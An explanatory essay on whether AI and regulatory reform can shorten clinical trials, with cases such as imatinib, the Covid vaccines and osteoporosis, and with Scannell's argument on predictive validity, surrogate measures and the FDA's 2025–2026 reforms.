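Imatinib is a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia. The first patient took it in June 1998, and the FDA approved it in May 2001, less than three years later. Brian Druker and colleagues reported that in an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took an adequate dose at an early stage of the disease, mostly within four weeks. The standard drug had already failed to help these patients, so researchers could see that imatinib worked without a large comparison group.

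Imatinib got through trials quickly for three reasons. A single abnormal protein drives this leukaemia, and imatinib blocks it. A simple blood test shows within weeks whether the drug is working. The FDA approved it on those early signs, before anyone knew how much longer patients would live. Later trials confirmed that they lived much longer. But the trials came after a long search, as researchers had found the abnormal chromosome responsible for the protein in 1960, 38 years before the first patient took the drug.

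Adagrasib, a drug for lung tumours with a particular mutation, took a similar route. It went from its first trial to an application for approval in only 2.9 years, and the FDA approved it because it shrank tumours.

The Covid-19 vaccines were faster still. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* gives a clinical development time of eight months for the Pfizer-BioNTech and Janssen vaccines in Europe, against a median of 7.3 years for the infectious-disease medicines it covers. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines as proof that trials can move quickly, and thinks regulators could arguably have approved them in about two months.

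Much of that speed came from conditions that other drugs lack:

- Earlier work on related viruses had shown which protein a vaccine should target.
- Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.
- Companies overlapped trial phases that they normally run one after another, and regulators reviewed the data as it arrived.
- Tens of thousands of people volunteered within months, and the virus was spreading fast enough to infect many of them.

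Even a very effective medicine can need a large or long trial if few participants are likely to get the disease. Pfizer's Covid vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, but the company still enrolled more than 43,000 people in its trial. By the main analysis in November 2020, 170 of them had caught Covid, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. An equally effective vaccine against a rarer infection would have needed far more people or far more time.

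The US FDA quickly authorised the Pfizer vaccine for emergency use, but did not give it full approval until August 2021, about 16 months after the first volunteers received it.

### What a strong effect does not shorten

Some diseases take years to show whether a treatment has worked. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, makes this case against Amodei in her 2026 Asimov Press essay *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She argues that he confuses how likely a trial is to succeed with how long it takes.

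Teslo's example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Researchers have an unusually reliable animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Fractures are uncommon even in people at high risk, so researchers have to wait for enough fractures to occur. She counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development.

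A very effective drug could shorten even a trial that has to count rare events. Suppose 1% of untreated patients break a hip each year. By the sample-size formula for yes-or-no outcomes, a three-year trial would need nearly 12,000 people per group if the drug prevents a fifth of those fractures, but only about 350 if it prevents nine-tenths. With nearly 1,100 people per group, a company could test the stronger drug in one year instead of three. Amodei is right that better drugs can shorten trials, provided they start to work at once. But a drug that prevents Alzheimer's may have to start working many years before the first symptoms, and enrolling more people would not make those symptoms appear sooner.

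Detecting rare side effects also requires many patients. Researchers have to give a drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. If only 25 people take the drug, researchers have a 78% chance of missing a side effect that affects one in 100.

The Janssen vaccine, one of the two fastest in the European data, had a main trial of about 44,000 participants, half of whom received the vaccine. In April 2021 US regulators paused its use after six of nearly seven million recipients developed a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. Even a very large trial could not have established a risk that small. Regulators can approve a drug early and watch for such harms afterwards. This is reasonable when patients would otherwise soon die, but much harder to justify for a drug that healthy people take for decades to prevent a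 disease.

Finding patients takes time too. IQVIA's Brian O'Dwyer, writing in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that enrolment offers the largest single opportunity to speed up trials. A trial of a highly effective drug needs fewer patients and attracts them more easily, but hospitals still have to set up the trial and check that each volunteer is eligible.

Manufacturing can cause the longest delays. The antibiotic oritavancin spent 223 months (more than 18 years) in clinical development, the longest of any medicine in the European infectious-disease study. Its makers had to change the production process several times, and an earlier applicant had withdrawn a request for approval in 2008. Few drugs have this much trouble, but every company has to show that it can make each batch to the same standard.

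### Scannell's argument about prediction

Faster trials would reveal failures sooner, but most drugs would still fail. The productivity researcher Jack Scannell argues that companies gain more from better predictions than from more candidates.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, point out that the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though research tools improved greatly. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year. Screening those compounds became ten times cheaper, and DNA sequencing eventually became more than a billion times faster.

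Their explanation is that the tests companies use to choose drugs have become worse at predicting results in patients. They measure this predictive validity as a correlation, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it ranks drugs perfectly. In their model, a change of only 0.1 in that correlation can offset a tenfold or hundredfold change in the number of candidates a company can test.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a company tests many candidates and picks the one with the highest score. On average:

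true quality of the winner = predictive validity × the winner's test score

Both quality and score are in standard deviations above the average candidate. The best of 1,000 candidates will typically score about 3.24, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85. The winner's true quality is then:

| Predictive validity | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 |

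Testing ten times as many candidates improves the top-scoring candidate from 1.62 to 1.93, and raising predictive validity from 0.5 to 0.6 has the same effect. When a test predicts poorly, a very high score is largely luck, so a bigger search mostly finds candidates with luckier scores.

Scannell and Bosley also suggest that good tests become scarce because a disease model that predicts well leads to good treatments, after which companies have less reason to work on that disease. Companies then move on to diseases with worse models. Osteoporosis fits this account, since it has a reliable rat model and effective drugs but few new ones in development. Teslo, however, blames the cost of trials for the small number of new drugs.

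If Scannell is right, AI that designs thousands of protein binders will help much less than AI that predicts what a drug will do in a patient. Better prediction would not shorten any one trial, but fewer trials would fail. Companies put about 15 drugs into trials for every one that regulators approve. If better prediction tripled the success rate, they would need about five.

The argument is hard to apply in practice. Companies rarely know the predictive validity of their tests, because they never give most rejected candidates to patients. Scannell and Bosley accept that many people in the industry would consider a 0.1 change in validity too small to matter or impossible to measure.

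Teslo also argues that slow trials delay better AI as well as the drugs themselves. Most models are trained on data from cells and animals, so improving them requires more data from people, which comes from trials. She therefore wants many more small, early trials whose main purpose is to learn how a drug behaves in the body.

### AI in the running of trials

AI can already draft documents, match patients to trials and help choose hospitals. Companies also hope that AI agents, such as those OpenAI acquired with Orchestra Bio, will spot delays before they grow.

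These tasks take a lot of time. The IQVIA Institute estimated that the gaps between trials totaled 17 months for a typical drug in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, and that they grew by three months in 2025. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, gave a much larger estimate, saying that 45% of the time between the start of Phase 1 and the application for approval was "dead time", according to Xtalks' *FDA Launches Real-Time Clinical Trials Pilot to Cut Drug Development Timelines*. He included paperwork and other tasks as well as gaps, which may explain much of the difference.

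A generous calculation shows how much AI might save. IQVIA's median is 120 months. Removing every gap between trials would save about 20. If a drug goes through three trials in a row, and each needs 16.3 months to enrol patients, halving enrolment would save about 24 more:

120 − 20 − 24 = 76 months

Human testing would then take a little over six years. A company would still have to treat patients, follow them and analyse the results.

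The industry's figures do not yet show any such saving. Roland found no evidence that AI had improved overall speed. Teslo expects AI to help only "at the margins" unless there is deeper reform. O'Dwyer blames some of the gaps on companies that are late to decide whether to continue, or that have not prepared for the next trial. An AI agent could warn managers about these problems, but the managers would still have to act on the warning.

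### Surrogate measures

A surrogate measure is an early sign used in place of the outcome patients care about, as blood counts were used in place of survival in the imatinib trials. Of all the possible changes, using surrogates has the best evidence of saving time. The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets companies use surrogates that are reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Wong and colleagues found that drugs in this programme spent a median of 4.9 years in clinical development, 2.3 years less than drugs in none of the special programmes. Some of that difference is probably due to the diseases involved, since many of the drugs treat cancer.

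Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. A 2015 study of cancer research, cited by Teslo, found that the FDA had accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The study also estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%.

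AI could help find new surrogates by searching for markers that change before patients get better or worse, but analysis is only part of the work. Researchers spent 12 years trying to establish bone density as a surrogate for fractures. Teslo attributes the delay to trial data scattered among companies, a lack of funding and an unclear regulatory process. If every new surrogate took that long, work started today would finish after Amodei's deadline.

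Relying on a misleading surrogate can also kill people. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs improved this surrogate, but when researchers later compared two of them with a placebo, the patients taking the drugs died more than twice as often.

### Alternatives to animal tests

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out many animal tests, beginning with those for antibodies. Companies would rely more on computer models, human cells and organs-on-chips, which are small devices that hold living human tissue. Nobody has yet measured how much time this saves across many drugs. Any direct saving would come mostly before human trials, a stage that AI has already cut from five years to one in the worked example.

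The bigger benefit could be higher predictive validity. In 2022 the company Emulate reported that its liver chip flagged 87% of the tested drugs known to harm patients' livers and none of the safe ones. Emulate sells the chip, and the test covered only 27 drugs. Liver damage is only one of many reasons drugs fail, and a liver chip cannot show whether a drug will slow dementia.

### The regulatory reforms of 2025 and 2026

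US officials have announced a series of reforms, partly because they fear losing trials to China. Most are too new for anyone to have measured whether they save time.

One of them shortens the final review. In June 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers for drugs it considers a national priority, aiming to review them in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. That could save most of the last year in the worked example, but only for drugs the agency selects.

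In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one large trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough for approval. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that Congress had allowed this since 1997, and that the FDA already approved many cancer and rare-disease drugs this way. Companies often run two large trials side by side, so dropping one saves more money than time. It may still speed up enrolment, because the remaining trial doesn't have to compete with a second one for patients.

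That spring the FDA announced trials whose results it could follow as they came in. AstraZeneca is running one in lymphoma and Amgen is setting up another in lung cancer. The agency hopes eventually to run trials with little or no gap between phases. If this worked for every drug, it would save at most the roughly 20 months those gaps now take. Researchers and companies have asked the agency to set specific goals and measures for a planned follow-up, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

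A wider programme, Operation TrialBlazer, followed in June. The FDA had found that some companies submitted more manufacturing data than required before Phase 1, so it clarified the rules. The agency estimates in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) that this can save a company 6 to 12 months, though a company that already submitted only the required data would save nothing.

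Early trials can start sooner in some other countries. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials, and the company only has to notify the regulator. A trial there can begin within 70 days of the final plan, according to *Operation TrialBlazer*, from the US health department (HHS). The FDA (2026) says that a first trial in people can take up to two years in the United States and finishes much faster in Australia and China. In September, the FDA began taking applications for a pilot scheme in which research institutions help companies prepare for such trials.

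The most radical idea is to abandon the sequence of phases. *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the department is considering this and is offering money to teams with new designs. The research programme, SURPASS, began on 30 September 2026 and has no results yet.

### How many attempts fit into a decade

Suppose AI and these reforms all worked very well. A company might then need one year of research before trials, six months for Phase 1, six months to enrol patients in a single larger trial and three months for review. That adds up to two and a quarter years, plus however long patients take to show a benefit:

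| Time to show a benefit | From first research to approval | Attempts that fit into ten years, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 4 |
| 1 year | 3.25 years | 3 |
| 4 years | 6.25 years | 1 |

Amodei wrote in 2024 that "a few tries" would be enough for radical progress. Under these very favourable assumptions, there would be time for that many in diseases that respond within a year. Trials for some advanced cancers can show a benefit within months. Showing that a drug prevents Alzheimer's would take at least as long as the time in the bottom row, and probably much longer. Showing that a drug prevents heart attacks can also take years, though the FDA accepts lower cholesterol as a surrogate for some drugs.

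A trial can show in about eight weeks whether a drug relieves depression, one of the mental illnesses Amodei hopes to cure, so slow trials are not the main reason it remains hard to treat. Researchers still do not know what causes most depression, and faster trials would mostly help them learn sooner that they had chosen the wrong target.
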